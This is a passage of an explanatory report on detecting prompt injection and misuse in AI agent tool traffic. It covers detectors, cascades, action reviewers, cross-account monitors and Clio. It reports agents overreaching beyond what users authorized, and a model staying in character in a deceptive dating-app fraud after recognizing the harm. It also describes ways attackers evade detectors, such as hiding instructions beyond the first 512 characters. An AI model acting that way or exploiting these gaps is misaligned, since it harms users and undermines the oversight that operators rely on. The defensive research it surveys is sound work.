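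The fourth kind is a reviewer, a second language model that reads a proposed action and decides whether to allow it. A reviewer can apply a written policy to an attack nobody has seen before. It is also the most expensive kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. Because the reviewer is also a language model, hostile text may mislead it.

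| Detector | What it reads | Cost | Can it block a call in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The text of one call or result | A millisecond or two | Yes |
| Anomaly detection | Usually counts, times, tools and sizes, compared with past behavior | Low, plus storage for past records | Sometimes, but often only after several unusual calls |
| Trained classifier | Arguments and results, or the model's activations | From almost nothing for a probe to the cost of running a small language model | Yes, unless it needs the finished session |
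| Language-model reviewer | The proposed call, and ideally the user's request | A request to another model | Yes, if the agent waits for the answer |

Any of these can miss an attack whose steps look harmless one at a time. For example, an agent could leak a contract by reading it and then emailing it, though each call looks normal. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the developers of three MCP defenses, including MCP-Guard, tested them only against attacks on single calls or single servers. It proposes analyzing calls as a sequence, as defenders of ordinary networks have done for years.

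### Sessions as graphs

In May 2026, Sultan Zavrak of Duzce University in Turkey published a test of attack detection, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The paper represents each agent session as a graph, with a node for every tool call. One kind of edge links each call to the next. The other links two calls when the later one seems to use data from the earlier one, for example when a file name near the start of a search result appears in the later call's arguments.

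Zavrak then gave each node one of two descriptions:

- **Metadata:** the name of the tool, the length of the response, and a number computed from the arguments that is the same whenever the arguments are the same.
- **Content:** two text embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. An embedding is a list of numbers (384 in this case) that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

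The main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It has 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In 82% of the attacked sessions, the attacker altered both the arguments and the result of a call, and in the rest, only one of them.

To compare detectors, Zavrak used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each session a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a score raises an alert. Lowering the threshold increases both recall and the false-positive rate. The curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one:

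AUROC = P(*s*<sub>attack</sub> > *s*<sub>benign</sub>),

with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every attacked session above every benign one scores 1.

These are the results on tasks that the detectors had not seen in training. The recall and false-positive rate are for each detector's default threshold:

| Detector | Reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
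|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Metadata | 0.640 | | |
| Graph network (GAT) | Content | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Content | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without the graph | Content | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

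Metadata did little better than guessing because these attacks change what the calls contain but mostly not which tools are called. Zavrak's metadata also left out the account, the client, the time and the network address, and an address list alone could have exposed the Drift thefts of 2025. So the score of 0.640 doesn't rule out useful detection from richer metadata.

The graph mattered very little. The two best detectors, random forest and XGBoost, combine many simple decision trees. They used pooled embeddings, which merge all the calls in a session into one list of averages and maximums and so discard the calls' order. This doesn't refute the case for reading sequences, because falsified arguments and results are often visible within a single call. Order would matter more for the attacks Zha and colleagues confirmed, in which one tool saves a forbidden script and another runs it.

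Operators usually have plenty of benign traffic and few known attacks, so Zavrak also tried pretraining a graph network on benign sessions before training it on labeled examples. This didn't help. With 10% of the labels, the pretrained network reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for one trained only on the labeled examples.

### Why random splits mislead

Researchers often split a dataset's sessions at random into training and test sets. In RAS-Eval, a random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets. When Zavrak split the data this way, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898, and the GAT network's content score rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

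Each task has on average about 47 attacked sessions and eight benign ones. Suppose one task is to look up a particular meeting, and the genuine calendar entry is 312 characters long. A classifier that has seen the task in training can learn that a response of 312 characters means a benign session and any other length means an attack. It would then do well on the test sessions for that task without having learned anything about attacks in general. The number computed from the arguments makes this easier, because the classifier can use it to recognize arguments it has seen before.

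Zavrak therefore assigned each task entirely to one of three groups, with 70% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. That leaves only 16 tasks in each test. Zavrak repeated the experiment with three random assignments, and the metadata score varied considerably (a standard deviation of 0.106).

Some memorization would be legitimate on a real server, where customers repeat the same tasks thousands of times. For example, a detector can use a memorized pattern of what a routine calendar lookup returns. But an attacker can choose an unusual task, so the lower scores are the safer estimate of the detector's performance.

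### From the benchmark to live traffic

About 86% of the sessions in RAS-Eval are attacks, so a detector that flagged every session would have 86% precision. XGBoost's precision there is about 99%, calculated from its recall and false-positive rate. If one session in 100,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise about 7,700 alerts for each real attack it caught. At five million calls a day, in sessions of five calls each, it would raise about 71,000 false alarms a day.

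The detector also runs only after a session has ended, when the contract has already reached the stranger. Zavrak intends it for audits and investigations. An alert an hour later could still let an operator revoke a stolen token, but the operator would first have to work out which calls belong to the same session, because MCP no longer labels calls by session.

The choice of language models raises another doubt. Eight models produced the benign sessions, but all the attacks targeted just one, glm-4-flash, so a classifier could score well by recognizing that model instead of the attacks. To check this, Zavrak trained a classifier to pick out glm-4-flash among the benign sessions from metadata, and it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that the metadata doesn't give the model away, but the metadata detectors barely worked. The successful detectors read text, including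 arguments that the model had written, and Zavrak acknowledges that the embeddings might reveal its style. The same check on the embeddings would have been more informative.

XGBoost did worse on a second dataset, ATBench, which has nearly equal numbers of safe and attacked sessions and over 2,000 different tools, compared with 34 in RAS-Eval. XGBoost's AUROC fell to 0.758 and its false-positive rate rose to 27%, even though Zavrak split these sessions at random. ATBench's sessions are short, typically two or three calls, and its attacks are subtler. On a mixture of several datasets XGBoost scored 0.986, but some of the benign sessions came from a source with no attacks, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the sources apart.

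Results also depended heavily on the kind of attack. In one test run, the GraphSAGE network caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 21 of 57 (37%) that altered arguments alone. Invariant Labs' 2025 email redirection attack belongs to the second group, since it changed only the recipient's address, which barely affects the embedding of a whole message.

This detector embeds only the first 512 characters of each text, so an attacker who knew this could easily evade it by putting instructions further down a long web page. None of the attacks in these datasets tried to evade the detector.

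### One alert in a hundred

Suppose an operator's detector is much better than Zavrak's, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 50 of the day's five million calls are malicious. The detector flags about 48 of the 50 along with 5,000 harmless calls, so its precision is about 1%.

If checking an alert takes five minutes, the operator needs more than 50 people working full time to find the 48 attacks.

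Now add a second detector that looks only at what the first one flagged, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Malicious calls | Harmless calls | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 50 | 4,999,950 | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 48 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by both stages | 43 | 50 | 46% |

One person could check the remaining 93 alerts in a day. The price is about five more missed attacks, which brings overall recall down to 85.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are malicious, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> the recall of each stage and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> their false-positive rates,

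precision = *p r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> / (*p r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*) *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>).

The multiplication assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so the second stage is as accurate on flagged calls as on ordinary ones. This is optimistic, because some legitimate calls, such as an administrator's export of 10,000 customer records for an audit, look like theft to almost any detector. If the second stage wrongly flagged 10% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, 500 of them would remain and precision would fall to 8%.

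### Cascades in production

Arrangements like this, in which a cheap detector decides what an expensive one will examine, are called cascades. Cunningham and colleagues built several at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden help, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious bypasses per 1,000 test attacks |
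|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

In the last system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the second stage, so the system uses roughly one-fortieth of the compute of running the single classifier on everything. It refused 0.05% of traffic, which is an upper limit on false refusals because some of the refused queries may have been real attacks. An earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards refused 0.38%.

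Cunningham and colleagues also found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore caught more jailbreaks than combining the two classifiers. An operator who can't read a model's activations might get a similar benefit by pairing detectors that use different evidence, such as the text of a call and the account's history.

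Google's cascade, described by Kramár and colleagues, monitored requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe decided alone when its score was very high or very low, and a language model decided the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and the improvements did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

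The range of scores treated as uncertain also affects how long screening takes. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a cascade that starts with classifiers running on CPUs. On a dataset of toxic language, widening the range from 0.10–0.20 to 0.00–0.30 sent most items to the slowest stage and raised the average time from about 59 to 75 milliseconds. On four other datasets, the same change made almost no difference in decision quality.

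### Reviewers that block tool calls

These cascades judge conversations. The coding agents Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now have reviewers that judge each agent's proposed actions, which is closer to a tool server's problem. The reviewers replace most of the approval prompts that people used to click through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file. A language model then gives a quick yes or no on the rest, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it says block, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both steps:

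| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Real overreach" means actions by Claude that went beyond what the user had authorized. There were only 52 such actions, so the 17% is a rough figure. The second step cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also let through about 11% of the real overreach the first step had caught. Since both steps use the same model and the same input, their errors are probably far from independent.

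How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends largely on what happens after a call is flagged. At five million calls a day, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would mean 20,000 wrongly blocked calls. No team could investigate them all, but in Claude Code a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way to do the task, and the user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A tool server could do something similar, for instance by saving a suspicious email as a draft for the user to send.

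The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results and the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a web page then can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A separate probe scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A tool server would have roughly the same limited view, because it receives the tool calls but not the user's request.

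OpenAI also relies on fixed limits for most actions and uses its reviewer for the rest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the company's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

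In synthetic tests, the reviewer detected 90.3% of overreach cases and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the tests included injections that deleted or altered data, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses not serious. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it does not monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox.

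An automated reviewer can catch far more dangerous commands than people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval prompts. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful with real systems, since the testers were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many of them don't read closely either.

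The same tests included attackers trying to fool the reviewer. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the reviewer missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public, it missed 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

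In another test that Anthropic commissioned, most of the protection against prompt injection came from the models rather than the reviewer. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer. The reviewer in Codex made a bigger difference, lowering the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

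### Choosing whom to inconvenience

An operator can catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms, as Anthropic did with its Claude Fable 5 model. The model's classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. After Amazon researchers found a way around them in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

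Better training can sometimes improve a classifier without simply moving its threshold. Anthropic initially released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its definitions of harmless requests in detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced these redirections by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced safety.

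Operators of tool servers have less attack data to train on than Anthropic, which could collect thousands of jailbreak attempts by paying people to make them. Zavrak had to rely on research benchmarks and hopes to test the detector on logs of real MCP attacks when these become available.

### Reading private content

In Zavrak's study, most of the ability to detect attacks came from reading arguments and results, which in the meeting example are the supplier's emails and the contract. Zavrak notes that if an operator is not allowed to read them, the metadata version, with an AUROC of 0.64, may be the only option.

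A classifier can examine a tool call in memory and then discard the text. This works for detecting a key in an outgoing message, but not an attack spread over many sessions or accounts, because the detector needs the earlier calls for comparison.

For this reason, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for organizations with which it had agreed to store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access.

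Many customers in regulated industries found even this hard to accept. Banks and hospitals have rules about who may see certain records, and adding a company that stores their data can mean notifying customers and changing contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. The system entered public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

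OpenAI announced a similar system in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's staff would learn only the category and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer would get the full alert. Customers who want OpenAI to store nothing must set up storage that they control, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

The right recipient for an alert depends on who is behind the misuse. If a thief is using a bank's stolen credentials, the bank is the right party to warn, but if people inside the customer's organization are responsible, a warning sent only to that organization might reach them. With OpenAI's version, the provider learns enough to restrict an account but can't find out whether the alert was a mistake unless the customer chooses to share the content.

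Hosted connector platforms face the same choice, since they handle the content of calls for many customers. A platform that handled five million calls a day and kept 30 days of content for its detectors would hold 150 million calls in one place, including any passwords and contracts in them. An attacker who broke in could read them without anyone's token. Storing each customer's records in that customer's own cloud account reduces how much a break-in exposes, unless the attacker takes over the detection software, which has to be able to read every customer's records.

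## 2025 to 2026: finding misuse spread over many requests and accounts

Operators also have to detect customers who misuse tools through their own accounts, such as by breaking into companies, collecting personal data in bulk or defrauding people. In these cases the agent does what its user wants, so a detector can't look for the mismatch between request and action that exposes many prompt injections.

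### A fraud made of ordinary messages

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio told users they were chatting with real people, but about three in four profiles were personas run by Claude. Users bought in-app coins to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages. That is about 36 messages per persona per day, a rate that an active human user could match.

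The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app. No single exchange showed the charges or the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character.

Tool calls can be just as uninformative. A recruiter's agent might search for a name, open a profile and add a row to a spreadsheet. An agent compiling a list of people to defraud would make the same three calls. To tell them apart, a detector has to look at larger units of activity:

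| Unit | Evidence it adds | Innocent explanation that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Call | A forbidden command or a leaked key | A security test |
| Session | The order of calls, such as a profile lookup followed by a message to a stranger | A sales email |
| Account | Volume and targets over several weeks | A busy recruitment agency |
| Group of accounts | The same payer, wording or schedule | Employees of one company |

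With each larger unit, the operator has to keep records for longer, and a wrong conclusion affects more people.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of misuse through agent tools. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into other organizations. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

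The group had built its software around MCP servers. One type of server ran commands on machines set up for hacking, another controlled a web browser, and others analyzed code or checked whether an attack had worked. The software split each intrusion into tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing a credential or extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators said they worked for security firms.

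Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that didn't work.

Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack" but doesn't specify which signal led to it. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Speed alone would have been weak evidence of misuse, since legitimate agents also send bursts of calls. But those bursts usually end when the task does, and few customers have a reason to keep scanning and testing credentials at dozens of unrelated organizations.

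The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and began developing systems to catch them earlier. Immediate bans limit the damage but may alert the operators before investigators have found the rest of the network.

The group ran its own tool servers, so no independent server operator could have reported it. Anthropic could see the requests to Claude, and the victims could see the intrusions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that Anthropic didn't explain how the activity was distributed across identities, so it is unclear whether monitoring each account separately would have been enough. The paper still recommends keeping a history for each user as a baseline, because banning accounts helped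 stop the campaign.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigators.

### Monitors that read a whole session

In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well monitors detect a harmful goal that a user has split into smaller requests within one conversation. Their benchmark has about 6,200 conversations between a user, an agent and its tools:

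- 1,165 in which the user makes a series of small requests, with a harmful overall goal in 582 of them
- 582 in which harmless requests are mixed in with the harmful series
- 1,644 copies of harmful conversations in which the agent refuses to continue
- 2,828 with a prompt injection, which the agent follows in 1,881 and refuses in 947

The researchers measured whether monitors flagged the harm and whether they did so at the right time. In one conversation, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 25 counts as timely, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

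They tested 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. These are results for four of them, all run on Google's Gemma 4 model:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split goals flagged | Split goals flagged in time | Injections flagged | Injections flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | Agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
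| Whole conversation | Intent of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% | None within the limit | None within the limit |
| Whole conversation | Agent's action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes that a model selects from the conversation | The quoted evidence | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped detect goals split over several requests. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often while the agent was still doing preparatory work. An early flag may be useful to an operator who only wants to review the account, but an operator who blocks automatically would interrupt people before the agent has done anything harmful.

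The monitor that judged intent failed on injections, where even its strictest setting flagged 63% of harmless conversations. The harmless conversations also contained an attacker's text, but the agent had refused to follow it. A monitor can distinguish them from successful attacks by checking the agent's actions, but not by detecting hostile text, since both contain it.

Even among monitors that judged actions, most flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request before doing anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms. That makes sense for deciding whether to block a call, but a team reviewing accounts might want to know about a customer whose agent keeps refusing harmful requests.

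A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for a busy service. The timing results are optimistic because the researchers chose thresholds using the test data. When they set thresholds on separate data, timely detection of split goals fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated all the tools, and Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores don't show how a monitor would perform against a determined adversary. The benchmark also puts each harmful goal in one transcript, but a real monitor may not have the whole goal in one place.

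### Gathering queries that serve one goal

If a harmful project is split across sessions, the operator first has to find the parts. In August 2026, *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues) proposed a method for this. The service stores past queries. When a new one arrives, a small model retrieves the past queries most likely to serve the same goal, and a language model classifies the whole set together.

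Ordinary search models look for queries on similar topics, but this task requires finding queries that serve the same goal. Liao and colleagues give the example of questions about ticket security features, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale sites. Together these could serve a plan to sell fake concert tickets, but an ordinary search model might group the printing question with other questions about printers. The researchers therefore trained a small model on pairs of queries that served the same goal, with queries serving other goals as counterexamples.

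They tested the method on reworded queries, so that it couldn't rely on matching phrases. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, retrieving five queries instead of one raised recall from 49.5% to 76.5% and lowered precision from 92.9% to 91.2%. Five queries chosen at random from those known to share the goal gave a recall of 77.5%, so better retrieval would probably have added little. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, had higher precision (95.3%) but a recall of only 58.5%.

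If half the test queries served harmful goals, a precision of 91.2% would mean the method wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones.

Liao and colleagues also hid the test queries among 50,000 real user queries. The retrieval model's first result shared the test query's goal 95.7% of the time, but only 77.2% of the time when the researchers added five similar queries with different goals for each test query. Similar queries therefore reduced the model's accuracy more than the size of the bank did. This test covered only retrieval, so it didn't measure how often the full method would wrongly flag real users.

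The method requires a service to store and search sensitive histories, which raises questions of privacy, consent and access. It also misses queries that a customer sends to another provider. Liao and colleagues warn that it may combine unrelated queries into an apparently harmful plan and block an innocent user. For example, a print shop employee who asks about ticket security could come under suspicion because strangers asked about resale sites. They present the method as a tool for monitoring and triage, not as a complete defense.

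### Clio and its successors

Retrieval starts from one query, but an operator may not know which queries to start from. Anthropic's Clio instead sorts a large sample of traffic into groups and lets staff look for anything unusual. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Clio computes an embedding of each summary and groups conversations with similar ones.
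3. A language model gives each group a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

In one group of requests, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. They also found accounts reselling access to Claude.

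Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the method costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, analyzing a million agent sessions would cost about $490 a day, though agent sessions are often longer than chats, which would raise the cost.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off both protections and lets a small number of authorized staff link the results to accounts, because investigators couldn't otherwise act on what they found.

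Clio can't find a rare event, such as one extremely harmful conversation, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Its groups can also include innocent users, so Anthropic doesn't take automatic action against accounts based on them alone.

To monitor Claude's use of computers, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This can expose harms that appear only in aggregate, such as click farms, which generate large numbers of fake clicks. *Urania* (2025) adds differential privacy to this kind of summarization. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the output. Clio's own protections are heuristic and lack such a guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information could be extracted from summaries like Clio's. Differential privacy suits usage statistics better than enforcement,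 which has to identify particular accounts.

Clio analyzes past conversations, so it can't stop a request in progress. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that groups activity across accounts as it happens. An ordinary monitor first scores each request, and the system adds it to the most similar group. When a group has enough suspicious activity from different sessions, a language model reads the strongest evidence together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

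The researchers hid 50 simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic and compared the new monitor with an ordinary one:

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

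The new monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. However, an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, so the attacker may still have finished some of the work. Both monitors did worse when harmless traffic increased tenfold, and attacks would probably be a much smaller share of traffic on a real service. On a service with a million harmless sessions a day, refusing 1.47% of them would mean 14,700 wrong refusals a day.

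Six people tried to defeat the monitor in a two-month test. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompts in different sessions.

### Linking accounts

Providers also group accounts by evidence other than the text of their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. The companies obtained over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, which would be unremarkable for a business customer.

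Accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, usage patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. A single request for expert data analysis is harmless, but Anthropic had further evidence in the tens of thousands of variations it received across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself, although other companies corroborated some of them.

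All of these signals can have innocent explanations. An agency may pay for its clients' accounts, a university may send thousands of people's traffic through one network address, and many businesses schedule reports for nine in the morning. Several signals together are much stronger evidence that accounts are connected, but employees of one company may match on all of them, so investigators still need evidence of misuse from the activity itself.

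Coincidences also multiply with the number of accounts. *N* accounts form

*N*(*N* − 1) / 2

pairs, or about 500 billion for a service with a million accounts. Even if two unrelated accounts matched on every signal only once in ten million pairs, the service would find about 50,000 false links. If its software then treated every chain of links as one group, a single false link could join an honest customer to a criminal network.

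Anthropic tries to attribute a whole network to one organization instead of banning accounts one at a time. In 2026 it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly identified network may serve several customers.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a service can't link the identities behind related requests, it must either miss more misuse or wrongly block more users. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* suggests stronger identity or payment checks, which would make disposable accounts harder to obtain. Honest customers would then have to provide more personal information, and some small developers might be unable to sign up.

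### Responding in proportion

An operator can start with mild measures while the evidence is weak and save the harshest for cases it has investigated:

| Response | What it limits | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the account | Bulk collection and mass messaging | Work takes longer |
| Require confirmation | Actions without a person's involvement | Interruptions |
| Disable one tool | The suspected type of misuse | One function stops |
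| Check identity | Disposable accounts | Delay and loss of privacy |
| Suspend the account | All activity, for a limited time | Every agent on the account stops |
| Ban the account and revoke its tokens | All access through the service | The customer has to rebuild its connections |
| Warn other providers | The same activity elsewhere | The customer may lose several services |

Before launching Claude's computer-use tool, Anthropic built in the option to turn it off for accounts that show signs of misuse, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. A connector platform could similarly block an account from sending email while still letting it read calendars. When Anthropic sees signs of abuse such as unauthorized resale, it can also require users to verify their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who don't.

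Asking the user to confirm an agent's actions can help against prompt injection, because a user whose agent has read a hostile invitation may reject the strange email it tries to send. A customer who is committing fraud will approve the agent's actions, so confirmation mainly slows the work down unless the request goes to somebody else, such as the company's administrator.

Wrongly suspending an account can affect far more people than its holder. If a platform suspends the developer of an email assistant, the assistant stops working for all of the developer's users. If the platform also revokes the stored tokens, every user will have to reconnect, as many did after the Composio breach.

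The customer may also be a victim. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's AI API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Canceling the key would stop the criminals, so the provider would not need to punish the company with a ban.

Some honest customers are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés, programmers asking security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. If an operator suspended accounts after a fixed number of flags, a programmer who works on security could reach the limit through ordinary work.

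Customers therefore need a way to appeal to someone who can see the evidence and reverse the decision. The operator should at least tell them what kind of activity raised suspicion and when, so that they can explain a legitimate project or discover a stolen key, though it may have to withhold details that would help abusers. Outsiders can't tell from a count of bans, such as Anthropic's 832, how many were mistakes. They would also need the number of appeals and reversals, and even those would miss customers who gave up without appealing.

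A ban may disrupt an honest customer more than a determined abuser. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. An honest company would obey the ban and stay offline until someone decided its appeal.

### Sharing signals between companies

The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. No AI provider could see the whole operation from its own records. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers and gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the apps in their stores.

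Sharing can also save time. If a connector platform discovers a fraud ring, its warning could help an email service stop the same people before they email more victims. Anthropic argues that no company can stop large networks of fraudulent accounts alone, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

But sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly suspended a customer, several others could suspend it too without having seen any misuse. If each company then reported its own suspension, the one error might look like several independent findings. Correcting the original record wouldn't help unless the correction reached everyone who had received the warning.

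Shared signals may also contain personal data or reveal what a business is working on, and the customer may not know that companies are exchanging them. The companies that know most about AI misuse are rivals, and they could use a shared blacklist to shut out a small competitor or a critic. Anthropic has attributed distillation to companies that sell competing models, though those attributions may be correct.

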